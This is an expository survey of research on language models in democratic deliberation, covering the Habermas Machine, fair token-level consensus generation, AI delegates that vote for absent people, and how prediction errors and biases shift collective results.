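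When separate groups all move in the same direction, they may have found the better argument, or the machine's statements may have swayed them. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that received more statements on the "agree" side moved further towards agreeing. They found no significant relationship, though the estimate was positive. The test would also miss subtler influence, such as which reasons a statement puts first. All the groups in the assembly used the machine, so they can't be compared with groups that discussed the same questions without it.

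### What happens to minority views

To see how much weight the statements gave to each side, the researchers turned every opinion and statement into an embedding. They then measured where each fell on a line in the embedding space from a text rejecting the position to one supporting it. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first winning statements gave minority opinions a matching weight of 0.29. The revised statements gave them a weight of 0.36, probably because a first statement close to the majority's view draws more criticism from the minority.

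These weights are rough. Position on the line had a correlation of 0.64 with participants' own ratings, which means it explained about 41% of the variation. The embedding came from the Sentence-T5 family. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe found that embeddings from an unmodified model of that kind can reflect shared wording rather than shared opinions, so a statement might score well because it repeats the minority's phrases, even if it doesn't support their demands.

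Opinions also moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A minority can therefore have more than its share of influence on the text and still lose members.

### Building fairness into each word

The Habermas Machine applies its voting rule to finished texts. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Carter Blair and Kate Larson object that this rule does not make the writing process fair. Their method applies a fairness criterion while the text is being generated, one token at a time.

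They model writing as a Markov decision process, a standard description of making choices in sequence. The state s is the text so far, an action a is the next token, and choosing it adds it to the text. A special token ends the statement. Each participant i is represented by a language model prompted with their opinion, and πᵢ(s, a) is the probability that this model gives to token a after text s. The participant's utility for a finished statement X is the product of these probabilities,

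Uᵢ(X) = πᵢ(s₀, a₁) × πᵢ(s₁, a₂) × … ,

which is the probability that their model would have written exactly X.

For this to work, a participant's model has to react to the right words. Blair and Larson tested this by making small changes to a text. When they told a model that it was morning for the user and swapped "spaghetti" for "pancakes" in a sentence about ordering food, the probabilities shifted most at that word. It is less certain that the totals match what people want. For 42 people who had rated statements about abortion, the average probability per token correlated only fairly weakly with their ratings, though the correlation rose when the prompt included more of what they had written.

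### Why a lottery can be stable when a single statement is not

Suppose Ana's utility is 0.8 for statement x and 0.1 for y, and Ben's is 0.1 for x and 0.8 for y. If the group adopts x, Ben can object that he is half the group and should decide the outcome half the time. A 50% chance of y would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to him, even if his utility were 0 the rest of the time, and x gives him only 0.1. Ana can object to y in the same way.

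A coin toss between x and y gives each person an expected utility of 0.45. Neither can do better alone, because half of 0.8 is only 0.4. They can't both do better together either, because their utilities add up to 0.9 under either statement.

This kind of stability is called the ex-ante core. Let p be a lottery, meaning a probability for every possible statement, and let Uᵢ(p) be participant i's expected utility. With n participants, p is in the ex-ante core if no group S and alternative lottery p′ exist for which

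(|S| / n) · Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p)

for everyone in S, with a strict inequality for at least one of them. "Ex ante" means before the draw. Once the coin has landed on x, Ben still has a statement he dislikes.

Blair and Larson find a lottery in the core by maximising Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected utilities. In the example, x alone gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, while the coin toss gives 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20, the highest possible value. A product falls sharply when anyone's expected utility gets close to zero, so maximising it protects people who could be left with very little if the sum were maximised instead. Making all of one person's utilities ten times larger doesn't change which lottery is chosen, because it multiplies every lottery's score by ten.

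A short proof shows that the result is in the core. If p maximises Nash welfare, moving a little probability towards any other lottery p′ cannot increase the product. It follows by calculus that the ratios Uᵢ(p′)/Uᵢ(p) sum to at most n over all n participants. If a group S had a valid objection, every member's ratio would be at least n/|S| and at least one would be higher, so the members' ratios alone would sum to more than n, which contradicts this bound.

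The program then turns the lottery into a rule for choosing each next token. A token's probability is the total probability the lottery gives to statements that begin with the text so far followed by that token, divided by the total probability it gives to all statements that begin with the text so far.

Blair and Larson tested this on artificial participants and 81 possible statements, each made of four tokens with three options per token. No coalition could improve on the Nash lottery, but as preferences became more polarised, coalitions could improve more and more on both the statement with the highest total utility and a lottery that gave every statement the same chance.

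Real texts are much harder, because two options for each of 50 tokens give more than a million billion possible statements. Blair and Larson propose choosing blocks of several tokens at once, which keeps the guarantee for the statements that remain. They also prove that the resulting loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large, because the blocks may exclude the statements that everyone would have liked.

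Using probability as utility also makes it hard for compromises to enter the Nash lottery. In the example, a compromise that Ana and Ben value equally would enter only if its utility were at least 0.45, more than half that of their favourites. One unexpected word can make a text ten times less probable, so few full-length compromises would reach that threshold. The lottery could end up choosing at random between partisan statements, which would be stable but would not give the group a real consensus.

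### Searching for a single fair statement

Most groups want one text, not a lottery. For them, Blair and Larson maximise egalitarian welfare, the utility of the least satisfied participant:

EW(X) = minᵢ log Uᵢ(X).

The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum without changing which statement is best for a participant. The full search is too large, so two shortcuts replace it. At each step, beam search extends the four most promising unfinished texts and keeps the best four results. Finite lookahead examines every continuation up to four tokens ahead before choosing the next token. Looking ahead matters because a controversial opening may lead to a qualification that everyone accepts, whereas a greedy search would tend to choose vague words.

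The comparison of methods used Llama 3.1 8B and three questions from the Habermas Machine's dataset. It measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 3 is equivalent to choosing each token from three equally likely options. The table gives the average perplexity for the participant whose model predicted the statement worst, so lower is better.

| Method | Worst-case perplexity |
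|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine's procedure with a prompted model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

This doesn't establish that people would prefer the beam search statements. No participants rated them, and the search selects for the same quantity that the test measures. Chinchilla wrote the original machine's statements, and Llama may assign them high perplexity because of their style, regardless of content. Perplexity is also low for predictable phrases, so it may favour bland statements. Blair and Larson acknowledge that they have no theorem for the single statement. The core guarantee applies only to the lottery.

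### The power to write the ballot

Voting on candidates gives little protection if the same model wrote them all. In the 25-participant election from the first section, the majorities form a cycle, so each of the three candidates beats one of the others. Whoever chooses which two go on the ballot can therefore make any of the three win, even if everyone votes honestly and the votes are counted correctly. Independence of clones doesn't help with options missing from the list, because it only deals with near-copies on it.

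The Knight First Amendment Institute paper confirms that the Habermas Machine did nothing to make its candidate statements diverse beyond preventing exact duplicates. The paper favors a set of candidates that reflects the range of opinion in the group, and suggests using embeddings to measure this. It also notes that a good compromise may be unlike anything the participants wrote, so a set that matches their opinions could still lack one.

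Critiques give participants some influence over the candidate statements. A participant who notices that every statement ignores renters can say so, and the experiment with withheld critiques suggests that this changes the next set. But how the complaint is used depends on the model, and participants cannot put their own wording on the ballot.

Token-level generation still leaves some of this power with a language model. Blair and Larson argue that prompting a model to write something fair leaves the definition of fairness to the model. Their explicit objective replaces that judgement, but a base language model still proposes the tokens that the search can choose from. The finite lookahead test allowed two options per step, so the search could not consider a phrase that this model ranked third, however much the participants would have liked it.

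A simpler remedy is to let people add candidates. Bakker and colleagues showed participants the other members' opinions alongside machine-written statements, and 65% of participants preferred the best machine-written statement to the best opinion. This is a weak test because the opinions weren't written to win support, but the comparison at least included human-written text. Asking for ratings also helps, because low ratings reveal a bad list, whereas a ranking always has a top place even if everyone dislikes every candidate.

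The problem gets worse as the group grows. In the Habermas Machine's experiments, at most five people wrote opinions, few enough for each of them to notice an omission. For 1,000 residents, the designers suggest forming 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, merging those statements in clusters of ten, and then merging the results into one. Everyone could inspect the text at each level. But a view held by two people at every table could be left out of all 100 statements in the first round, even though it has 200 supporters.

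### Why should the losers accept the result?

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali think language models shouldn't be used in formal democratic decisions. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024), they argue that one of democracy's main purposes is to let people with conflicting interests live together, which requires giving the losers a reason to accept defeat. After a majority vote, anyone can see how the ballots produced the result. If a language model produces a consensus statement, a dissatisfied minority can't inspect or repeat the steps, and can't rule out bias or deliberate manipulation of the model.

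The designers' best reply is that the Habermas Machine doesn't leave the choice to the writer. The Schulze method is a public formula, and the last rankings in each round come from the participants, so anyone on the losing side can recount them. The designers also propose showing people their predicted rankings during the discussion so that they can correct the predictions. This answers the objection about the count, but a minority still wouldn't know why the text they would have supported never appeared.

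Lazar and Manuali also doubt that politics is short of proposals. They think a statement may win approval by being vague enough to hide disagreement, and that people in an experiment compromise easily because they have little to lose. The outside judges in the UK study found the machine's statements more informative than the mediators', which is evidence against vagueness in groups of five. For larger groups, the designers warn that maximising endorsement could produce short, bland statements. They say that information about what people think is lacking, rather than ideas, and mention the revision of US rules for allocating donor kidneys, where public consultation led to a widely praised result but took 20 years. They consider it an open question whether people would take part in good faith with real political stakes.

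Some critics object to the lack of contact between participants. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, find the machine's name misleading because Habermas was describing how people change when they have to justify themselves to each other. "A mere addition of statements is no substitute for deliberation," they write. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts the statistics but calls for AI that strengthens the human relationships in deliberation. The machine's designers point out that private writing removes social pressure. In their surveys, participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pushed towards a view. The designers concede that a policy may be harder to carry out if the people who agreed to it have not learned to trust each other.

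### Advice or binding decision?

Revel and Pénigaud think machine-written statements can help a group understand itself, but they oppose making them binding. Reasonable voting rules, such as Borda and plurality, can pick different winners from the same profile. They argue that no procedure can therefore discover what "the people" want as if it were an existing fact. Every result is one defensible picture of the group, and opponents must remain free to dispute it. If officials treat a machine's statement as the people's actual will, anyone who disagrees seems to be opposing the people.

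They add three arguments specific to language models. First, consent requires rules that everyone understands and that everyone knows the others understand. A show of hands meets this requirement, but a neural network doesn't. Second, someone must answer for a decision, and a model bears no responsibility for its outputs, though it can produce a plausible justification for any of them. Third, if people came to regard the model as wiser than themselves, nobody would feel qualified to overrule it.

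The designers agree that the machine isn't meant to produce binding policy on its own, and they describe its outputs as proposals that participants can criticise, revise and reject. Blair and Larson likewise want their consensus statements treated as material for discussion until researchers understand the methods better.

The harder case is a text that a machine drafts and people then ratify. Tessler and colleagues list contracts, legislative discussions and constitutional conventions as possible uses, all of which can end in binding documents. A vote makes people responsible for the result, much as a parliament takes responsibility for a bill that civil servants drafted. But a yes-or-no vote on one text leaves the drafter with considerable power. Suppose everyone rates the status quo 1, the machine's text 3, and some text that nobody has written 6. The machine's text passes unanimously.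 If participants could propose amendments or rival texts, the better one would have a chance.

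## Models that speak and vote for absent people

The procedures so far count only the views of people who write an opinion, rate a statement or rank drafts. Most people affected by a decision do none of these things. A language model acting as a delegate can speak or vote for them, even in a decision they have never heard of.

Low turnout is the main argument for delegates. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote for them at company meetings. Vanguard, a large fund manager, ran a pilot that let investors choose a voting policy for their shares, but only 2% of those eligible opted in. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) cite this figure in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* and propose that a language model vote for each investor.

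Absence can also make a series of decisions less fair. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, simulated groups that vote repeatedly. When some voters stayed away, people had longer runs of results they disliked, and influence became more unequal. Giving each absent voter a delegate trained on that voter's preferences brought these measures close to their levels under full turnout. The delegates were simple preference-learning programs, not language models, and they learned from simulated voters, whose preferences are probably easier to learn than those of real people.

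### What goes in and what comes out

A model acting as a delegate may receive a few demographic facts, a record of past votes, an interview or a memory that grows over time. It may return a ballot, a ranking, a written opinion or a number. In the shareholder proposal, the model receives an investor's background and policy preferences, preferably with reasons, and returns the probability that the investor would support a motion. If vᵢ is investor i's share of the fund's money and pᵢ is this probability, the estimated support is the sum of vᵢ × pᵢ over all investors. The fund can then split its votes in that proportion or cast them all for the majority side.

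Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each probability to a yes or no before counting the votes, and this choice can change the result. Suppose three investors with equal stakes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 of supporting a motion. Rounding gives two votes out of three in favor, while averaging the probabilities gives 43% support.

They also hope that delegates will eventually vote as investors would if they had time to study every motion. Mistakes would then be much harder to spot, because an investor who disagrees with a delegate's vote may have found an error or may not have studied the motion enough.

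### Faithful answers and faithful outcomes

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a delegate as faithful if the group reaches the outcome it would have reached with the person present. A more obvious test would compare the delegate's answers with those the person would have given.

They consider matching a person's answers too strict a test in some ways and too loose in others. A delegate that writes "cut the tax" where the person would have written "the tax should come down" fails an exact match, although the difference is unlikely to matter. But a near match can cause serious errors when a decision takes several steps. If the delegate's critique of a draft omits one objection, the draft may be revised differently, and everyone else then responds to a different text.

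The formal version compares what the outcomes are worth to the participants. Let π* be the behaviour of the real group, π̃ the behaviour of the same group with one or more delegates in it, and τ the decision mechanism, such as a voting rule or an AI mediator. Let Q(ω) list the payoff that each participant gets from outcome ω. The delegates' shortfall is

max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] ),

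where E is the expected value and L measures how far apart the two lists are. A shortfall of zero means that the delegates leave everyone's expected payoff unchanged under every mechanism and payoff function considered. Jarrett and colleagues prove that perfect copies of people always meet this standard. Imperfect copies can meet it too, if the mechanism ignores the features in which they differ from the person, such as writing style.

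Under the outcome standard, a delegate can vote against its person's wishes in a lopsided vote and still count as faithful. If 70 people support a motion and 31 oppose it, the motion passes even if one delegate on either side votes wrongly. In a vote of 51 to 50, one such mistake by a supporter's delegate reverses the result. Someone who is usually in a small minority could therefore have a delegate that counts as faithful but never expresses their view. Comparing the delegate's answers with the person's would reveal this, so it makes sense to use both standards.

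To test whether language models can meet the outcome standard, Jarrett and colleagues used data from the Habermas Machine, covering 2,290 participants in 1,662 group discussions. They fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla to write participants' critiques of the first group statement. Each model acted as a delegate for a participant who had already given an opinion on the question. It received the question, that opinion, the group statement, and the opinions and critiques the participant had written on other questions.

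This record of past writing helped the models most. They predicted the real critiques much less well when given a demographic profile instead, and adding demographics to the record made almost no difference. In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model, with 30 billion parameters, generated a critique with the same concern, while the smaller one, with 1 billion, generated only praise for the draft.

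The researchers then ran the mediator again with the delegates' critiques. Predicted agreement with the revised statement hardly fell when the fine-tuned models replaced one participant or the whole group, but it fell noticeably more with models that were not fine-tuned. Another language model estimated this agreement, and no participant rated the new statements. The mediator's revised statements also tended not to reflect unusual critiques, which makes it easier for a delegate to pass the test when it replaces only one person. Jarrett and colleagues built the delegates to simulate and improve decision procedures, and they do not advocate using them to replace people who are accountable for a decision.

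### What a general interview leaves out

Few people have written down their views on the question being decided, so a delegate often has to start from an interview. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested how much a general interview about a person's life helps. A language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour, asking about ten psychological themes and following up on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices.

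GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of answers correctly with the full interview transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the other participants' most common answer would have been right 40.7% of the time. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points from the interview.

The transcripts mostly lacked the information needed to predict people's choices. A second model checked 453 wrong predictions and, in 85% of them, found nothing in the interview that would separate the person's choice from the other options. The interviews did contain information about personality. With only the core answers, GPT-5 could guess people's self-reported Myers-Briggs type, a popular personality label, within two attempts 33% of the time. Adding the follow-up answers raised this to 54%. But knowing that someone is cautious or values loyalty isn't enough to predict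 whether they would report a friend.

Predictions were much better in the abortion survey in *Generative Social Choice*, probably because people had already answered questions about abortion before the model predicted their views on it. Su and colleagues also acknowledge earlier work in which models used two-hour interviews to reproduce people's survey answers fairly well. Their own sample is small and they wrote the dilemmas themselves, so the result may not carry over to a vote on something like a bus route. Still, they advise against letting delegates make choices about values without checking with the person first.

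### Model voters in Zurich

*LLM Voting*, an early experiment on complete ballots published in October 2024, shows other ways a delegate can go wrong. It used votes from 180 university students on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 possible projects in Zurich. The researchers gave the same list and instructions to 180 simulated voters running on GPT-4 Turbo and another 180 on LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. The four ballot formats were approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, dividing ten points, and ranking a top five.

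They compared the resulting project rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of projects the same way and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

The ballot format affected the models more than the students. The students' rankings under the four formats had an average τ of 0.81, so they ordered about 90% of project pairs the same way. The average was 0.71 for GPT-4 and about 0.45 for LLaMA-2. When voters could approve any number of projects, the median student approved ten and the median GPT-4 voter approved five. LLaMA-2 often assigned more than the ten points allowed.

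The models also showed order effects, meaning that their answers changed just because the options were listed differently. Reversing the list changed LLaMA-2's collective ranking so much that only about 40% of pairs kept their order (τ = −0.2). GPT-4 was less affected, but reversing the projects' ID numbers without changing the list order moved some of its lowest-ranked projects up. The models did not simply favour whatever came first, so there was no obvious correction. Each voter also gave plausible reasons for its choices, so someone reading a single ballot would not have noticed the problem. The students all saw the projects in the same order, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been less affected.

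To make its simulated voters more like particular students, *LLM Voting* gave each one a persona, a short description of a student's home district, favourite type of project and main concerns. The personas raised the average overlap between a GPT-4 ballot and the matching student's ballot from 0.18 to 0.30, where 1 means identical choices. For ballots of five projects, that is a rise from about one and a half shared projects to just over two, while random choices would share about one. GPT-4's collective ranking also moved closer to the students', with τ rising from 0.39 to 0.54.

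But the personas made GPT-4's votes too self-interested. The students gave only about half of their votes to projects in their own district or of their favourite type, while GPT-4 gave those projects a larger share. A description of what someone likes doesn't show how willing they are to vote for what other people like, unless they are asked about that too.

These models are now several generations old, so the size of their errors can't be used to predict how current models would do. The checks are still worth repeating for any new delegate, since they only require shuffling the list and changing the ballot.

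### Habermolt

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, report on a public website where delegates discuss questions and agree on statements while their users are away. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 delegates and 2,404 opinions. The procedure runs as follows:

1. **Interview and memory.** The delegate chats with its user and stores what it learns in a memory, a free-text document that the user can edit.
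2. **Joining.** On a schedule set by the user, the delegate goes through the open deliberations and joins those where the model rates its memory as sufficient. The user can also send it to a particular deliberation, which starts an interview on that topic.
3. **Opinion.** The delegate writes two to four sentences in the user's name. The prompt requires a clear position in the first sentence and forbids hedging or presenting both sides. If the memory gives no clear signal, the delegate should state that it has no clear position.
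4. **Candidate statements.** Each delegate can read all the opinions and add a statement if an important position is missing. There is no central writer, unlike in the Habermas Machine.
5. **Vote.** Every delegate ranks the statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner.
6. **Revision.** Users can change the memory, opinion, ranking or statement at any time, and the platform recalculates the result.

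A deliberation has no fixed end, so new statements keep arriving after delegates have voted. The platform inserts each one at the middle rank of every existing ranking until the delegates next run. Low and colleagues call this unbiased, but it can favor the new statement. With three statements already ranked, the middle rank is second, so the new one goes above two of the three on every list. If the three old statements each hold first place on a third of the lists, the new one beats each of them by two to one and wins before the delegates have compared it with the others.

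To test whether delegates express distinct views, Low and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of opinions in the same deliberation. The average similarity was 0.745 for 766 opinions that delegates wrote from memory and 0.649 for 33 opinions that followed an interview on the topic, so the opinions that followed an interview were more varied. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from delegates that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, were no more varied, with an average similarity of 0.747.

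The models seem to have filled gaps in their memories with their own typical answer to the question. Delegates with longer memories wrote slightly more similar opinions, not more varied ones. However, 33 opinions are very few, and users who complete an interview on a topic may hold stronger or more unusual views about it. Some of the similarity may also be in wording rather than stance. More variety doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy either. In the Zurich experiment, raising GPT-4's temperature, which makes its output more random, made the ballots much more varied but brought the result no closer to the students'.

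### Ten ways to get one statement from many delegates

Delegates on Habermolt both write statements and vote on them, so a delegate might write to win rather than to represent its user. To see whether this did any harm, Low and colleagues compared ten methods for producing a consensus statement on ten deliberations. Three methods used a single call to a language model that read all the opinions. Two used the platform's real statements and combined the real rankings with either the Schulze method or a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each statement from its pairwise wins. In two others, a model wrote 15 candidates and the delegates only ranked them. The last three chose among statements that each delegate had written from its user's point of view.

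Two judge models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, scored the results. For representativeness, each judge read a delegate's profile and opinion, then chose between a method's statement and the one from the basic single call. For actionability, each judge rated statements from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (text that could pass for legislation). Each cell gives the OpenAI judge's score first and the Anthropic judge's second.

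| Method | Preferred to the basic single call | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt with the Schulze method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Habermolt's rankings with Bradley–Terry | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| Single call, basic prompt | 50% / 50% (by definition) | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Single call, asked to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Single call, asked for a strongly held position | 42% / 71% | 1.7 / 1.1 |
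| 15 varied candidates, delegates rank | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| 15 strong candidates, delegates rank | 14% / 23% | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Statements from each user's view, delegates rank | 20% / 37% | 1.8 / 1.5 |
| Same, judge picks the most acceptable of the top three | 23% / 42% | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Same, judge picks the most disagreeable | 13% / 11% | 1.9 / 1.2 |

Habermolt's procedure produced the most representative statements, and a single model call that asked for specifics produced the most actionable ones. Low and colleagues see a trade-off between representativeness and actionability. Naming who must do what by when will lose some supporters, so statements that keep everyone's support tend to be vague. Habermolt's winning statements scored around 2 for actionability, meaning that they gave a direction without specifics. Letting delegates both write and rank the statements did no visible harm,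 since the methods that separated the two tasks did worse.

The size of the trade-off depends on the judge. The OpenAI judge preferred the specific statement to the basic one for only 26% of delegates, but the Anthropic judge did so for 87%, almost as often as it preferred Habermolt's winner. By the Anthropic judge's scores, a group could get a far more actionable statement with hardly any trade-off. With ten deliberations and such different results, it is hard to know which judge is closer to the truth. Both judges compared statements with the delegates' opinions without asking users, so if a delegate had misunderstood its user, a statement could score well by repeating the mistake.

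Low and colleagues suggest that designers who want both qualities could have a model rewrite the winning statement in more specific terms. The rewritten text would need another vote, because some delegates might reject the new details.

### The right to revise

Habermolt relies on its users to catch misrepresentation, but of 91 people whose delegate on the platform had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. The platform does not distinguish these cases, so the lack of revisions is not evidence that the delegates were accurate.

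Low and colleagues studied 15 complaints in which users explained what was wrong, about half of them sent after an email asking for a review. Some users toned down absolute claims, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a second consideration that the delegate had left out, and one couldn't understand the text. The prompt bans hedging and presenting both sides, which may have caused some of the first two kinds of error.

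Complaints did not always change a delegate's conclusion. One user rejected an argument for world government by pointing to the failure of Soviet central planning. The delegate rewrote the argument to concede the historical point but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up. Even a successful correction normally changes only the memory and the opinion in question. Opinions the delegate has already submitted elsewhere stay unchanged, so the more active a delegate has been, the more its user has to correct.

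Every week, the platform emails each user one recent action by their delegate that they might disagree with. A model chooses it by comparing the delegate's actions with its memory of the user. This can catch an opinion that departs from the memory, but it will miss a mistake in the memory itself, which affects every deliberation.

Low and colleagues propose prompting users more often, especially when the risk of misrepresentation is high. They also want users to indicate whether the delegate got them wrong or they have changed their minds, since only the first is an error. They further propose dividing the memory into separate entries and recording which opinions each one shaped, so that a correction to an entry could be applied to all of those opinions. In a later essay, *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys add that a delegate should recognise when it is guessing.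 They also suspect that people don't check their delegates because nothing depends on the outcome, and want deliberations to matter enough that people return to check.

The platform could also ask a random sample of users to check one opinion each. If 20 out of 100 reported a serious error, the platform would have a rough error rate for everyone, including those who never log in. It could then warn readers of the result or stop delegates from acting on memory alone. This would not correct the other users' opinions, but it would take far less effort than asking everyone to review everything.

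### Consent and accountability

Drawing on political theory, Fulay, Demir and colleagues note that representation normally requires people to authorise their representative and be able to hold it to account. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) similarly argues that, for AI systems in general, democratic legitimacy depends partly on people's ability to object to ongoing action and revoke their consent. Habermolt's users authorise their delegates only in general terms. The delegate then chooses the deliberations, and its user may not know that they exist. Low and Duys acknowledge that learning what someone would prefer falls far short of having a mandate to act for them. They write that if users never return, the delegate comes to reflect the company that built the model.

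People may also want more than accuracy from a delegate. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways for 746 Americans to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. In the first, participants joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In the second, a delegate interviewed them and spoke in their place. In the third, a single model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single model.

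Participants generally agreed that their delegate represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap between the delegate and direct discussion. Some missed having control, and one felt the delegate had been "steamrolled". Participants did not rate the two significantly differently on procedural fairness. Everyone else in these discussions was an AI agent, and the budget was hypothetical. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare a delegate with a discussion among real people, opinions split evenly.

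Accurate delegates may also have unequal influence. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that the final budget was closer to a person's preferences when their delegate spoke later or wrote longer messages. Delegates running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. Two people with the same views could therefore affect the result differently because they chose different companies' models. By Jarrett and colleagues' standard, this is a failure of representation even if both delegates report their person's views correctly.

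A platform has to decide how to treat users who don't respond when their delegate proposes a vote. It could count the vote only after the user approves it. That would give real consent, but turnout might fall back towards the 2% in Vanguard's pilot, and the delegate would be little more than a drafting aid. If the platform treats silence as approval, almost everyone's vote is counted, but hardly anyone checks how their delegate voted. A platform could compromise by letting unapproved opinions inform a discussion but requiring approval for binding votes. Publishing the approved and unapproved totals separately would show how much of the support came from people who had reviewed their delegate's position.

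## How individual errors change the collective result

If a platform counts votes that nobody has approved, some of them will be wrong. Whether the wrong votes change the result depends on how many there are, whether they err in the same direction and how the voting rule turns votes into winners. The worst-case bounds proved for slates assume that errors fall where they do the most damage, but real errors often do less damage than that.

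### Random error, shared bias and lost diversity

Suppose 100 absent people would vote 60 to 40 for A over B, and a model predicts their votes. Random errors affect A's and B's supporters at the same rate. A shared bias shifts many predictions in the same direction. The predictions lose diversity when the model gives people who disagree the same answer, usually the most common one. The table shows how each affects a majority vote and a rule that divides ten seats in proportion to the votes.

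| Predictions | Votes for A | Majority winner | Seats for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 60 | A | 6 and 4 |
| 15% wrong at random | about 57 | A | 6 and 4 |
| 12 of A's supporters counted for B | 48 | B | 5 and 5 |
| Everyone given the most common view | 100 | A | 10 and 0 |

Under the majority rule, the loss of diversity does not change the result, but the bias reverses it. Under the proportional rule, A loses only one seat from the same bias, while the loss of diversity leaves B's supporters with no seats.

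Random errors cancel only partly. If a fraction e of the predictions in each camp is wrong, the expected lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e, which here reduces it from 20 votes to 14. A small lead can then vanish by chance. If 1,000 people split 520 to 480 and 15% of predictions are wrong at random, the predictions give the wrong side a majority about one time in ten. With 10,000 people split in the same proportions, this happens less than once in 10,000 times.

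A larger electorate does not protect the result against bias. If a model misclassifies 5% of A's supporters as B's but makes no errors about B's supporters, A's predicted support is 49.4% instead of 52%, however many people vote.

### Ten voters at 45%

A platform can also lose diversity of opinion through the way it counts, even when its predictions are right. Suppose each of ten voters has a 0.45 probability of supporting an option. Averaging the probabilities gives 45% support. Many systems instead run the model several times for each voter and record the most common answer. With enough runs, that answer is "oppose" for all ten voters, and the platform reports 0% support.

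Extra runs per voter make the error worse. Expected support falls from 41% with five runs to about 16% with 101 and below 0.1% with 1,001.

The ten voters would reject the option either way, but in other cases the choice of method can reverse the result, as with the three investors in the previous section.

In October 2026, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, proved a lemma about this difference. Suppose several models, or several runs of one model, each estimate a group's support by averaging probabilities, and every estimate is within ε of the truth. Then any weighted average of the estimates is also within ε. The proof takes one line. If θ is the true support, θₘ is estimate m and the weights wₘ are non-negative and sum to 1, the error of the weighted average is

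Σ wₘ(θₘ − θ),

which is an average of the individual errors and so cannot be larger than the largest of them.

The guarantee doesn't hold for majority voting over runs, because this method rounds each voter's probability to 0 or 1 before adding the results. In an example from Qi and colleagues, every voter has a 0.6 probability of voting Democratic and true support is 60%, but the majority method reports 100%. Averaging can still be inaccurate under the lemma, because if every estimate is ten points too high, their average is too.

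### Three emulated presidential elections

Qi and colleagues compared the two methods using the American National Election Studies, surveys that ask Americans how they voted. They used 3,793 respondents from 2012, 1,978 from 2016 and 5,141 from 2020. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B each person's race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, and each model named a candidate five times per person.

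In 2020, Claude predicted 84.8% of individual votes correctly and Llama predicted 85.8%. Their estimates of the overall Democratic share were off by 3.1 and 1.4 points, respectively. Errors within groups were generally larger. Across the three elections, Claude underestimated men's support for the Democrat by 8.5, 9.4 and 10.6 points and overestimated women's support by 3.3, 8.6 and 3.5 points. These errors partly cancel in the total, but they would cancel less if most of the absent voters were men.

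Switching from majority voting to averaging hardly helped. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents, although about one answer in six was wrong. No group's share moved by more than 1.5 points. The ten-voter example assumes that a model's answers vary when the evidence is weak, but Claude's rarely did. Llama's answers differed between runs for 10% to 16% of respondents, yet averaging did not consistently reduce its group errors either.

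The errors came partly from stereotypes. When the profile stated only a person's gender, Claude assigned all men to one candidate and all women to the other in all 20 repetitions. Giving Claude the full profile weakened this effect but did not remove it. Leaving gender out of the 2020 profiles cut Claude's largest gender error from 10.7 to 6.2 points, and leaving out education cut its largest education error from 10.9 to 3.9 points, with little change in accuracy.

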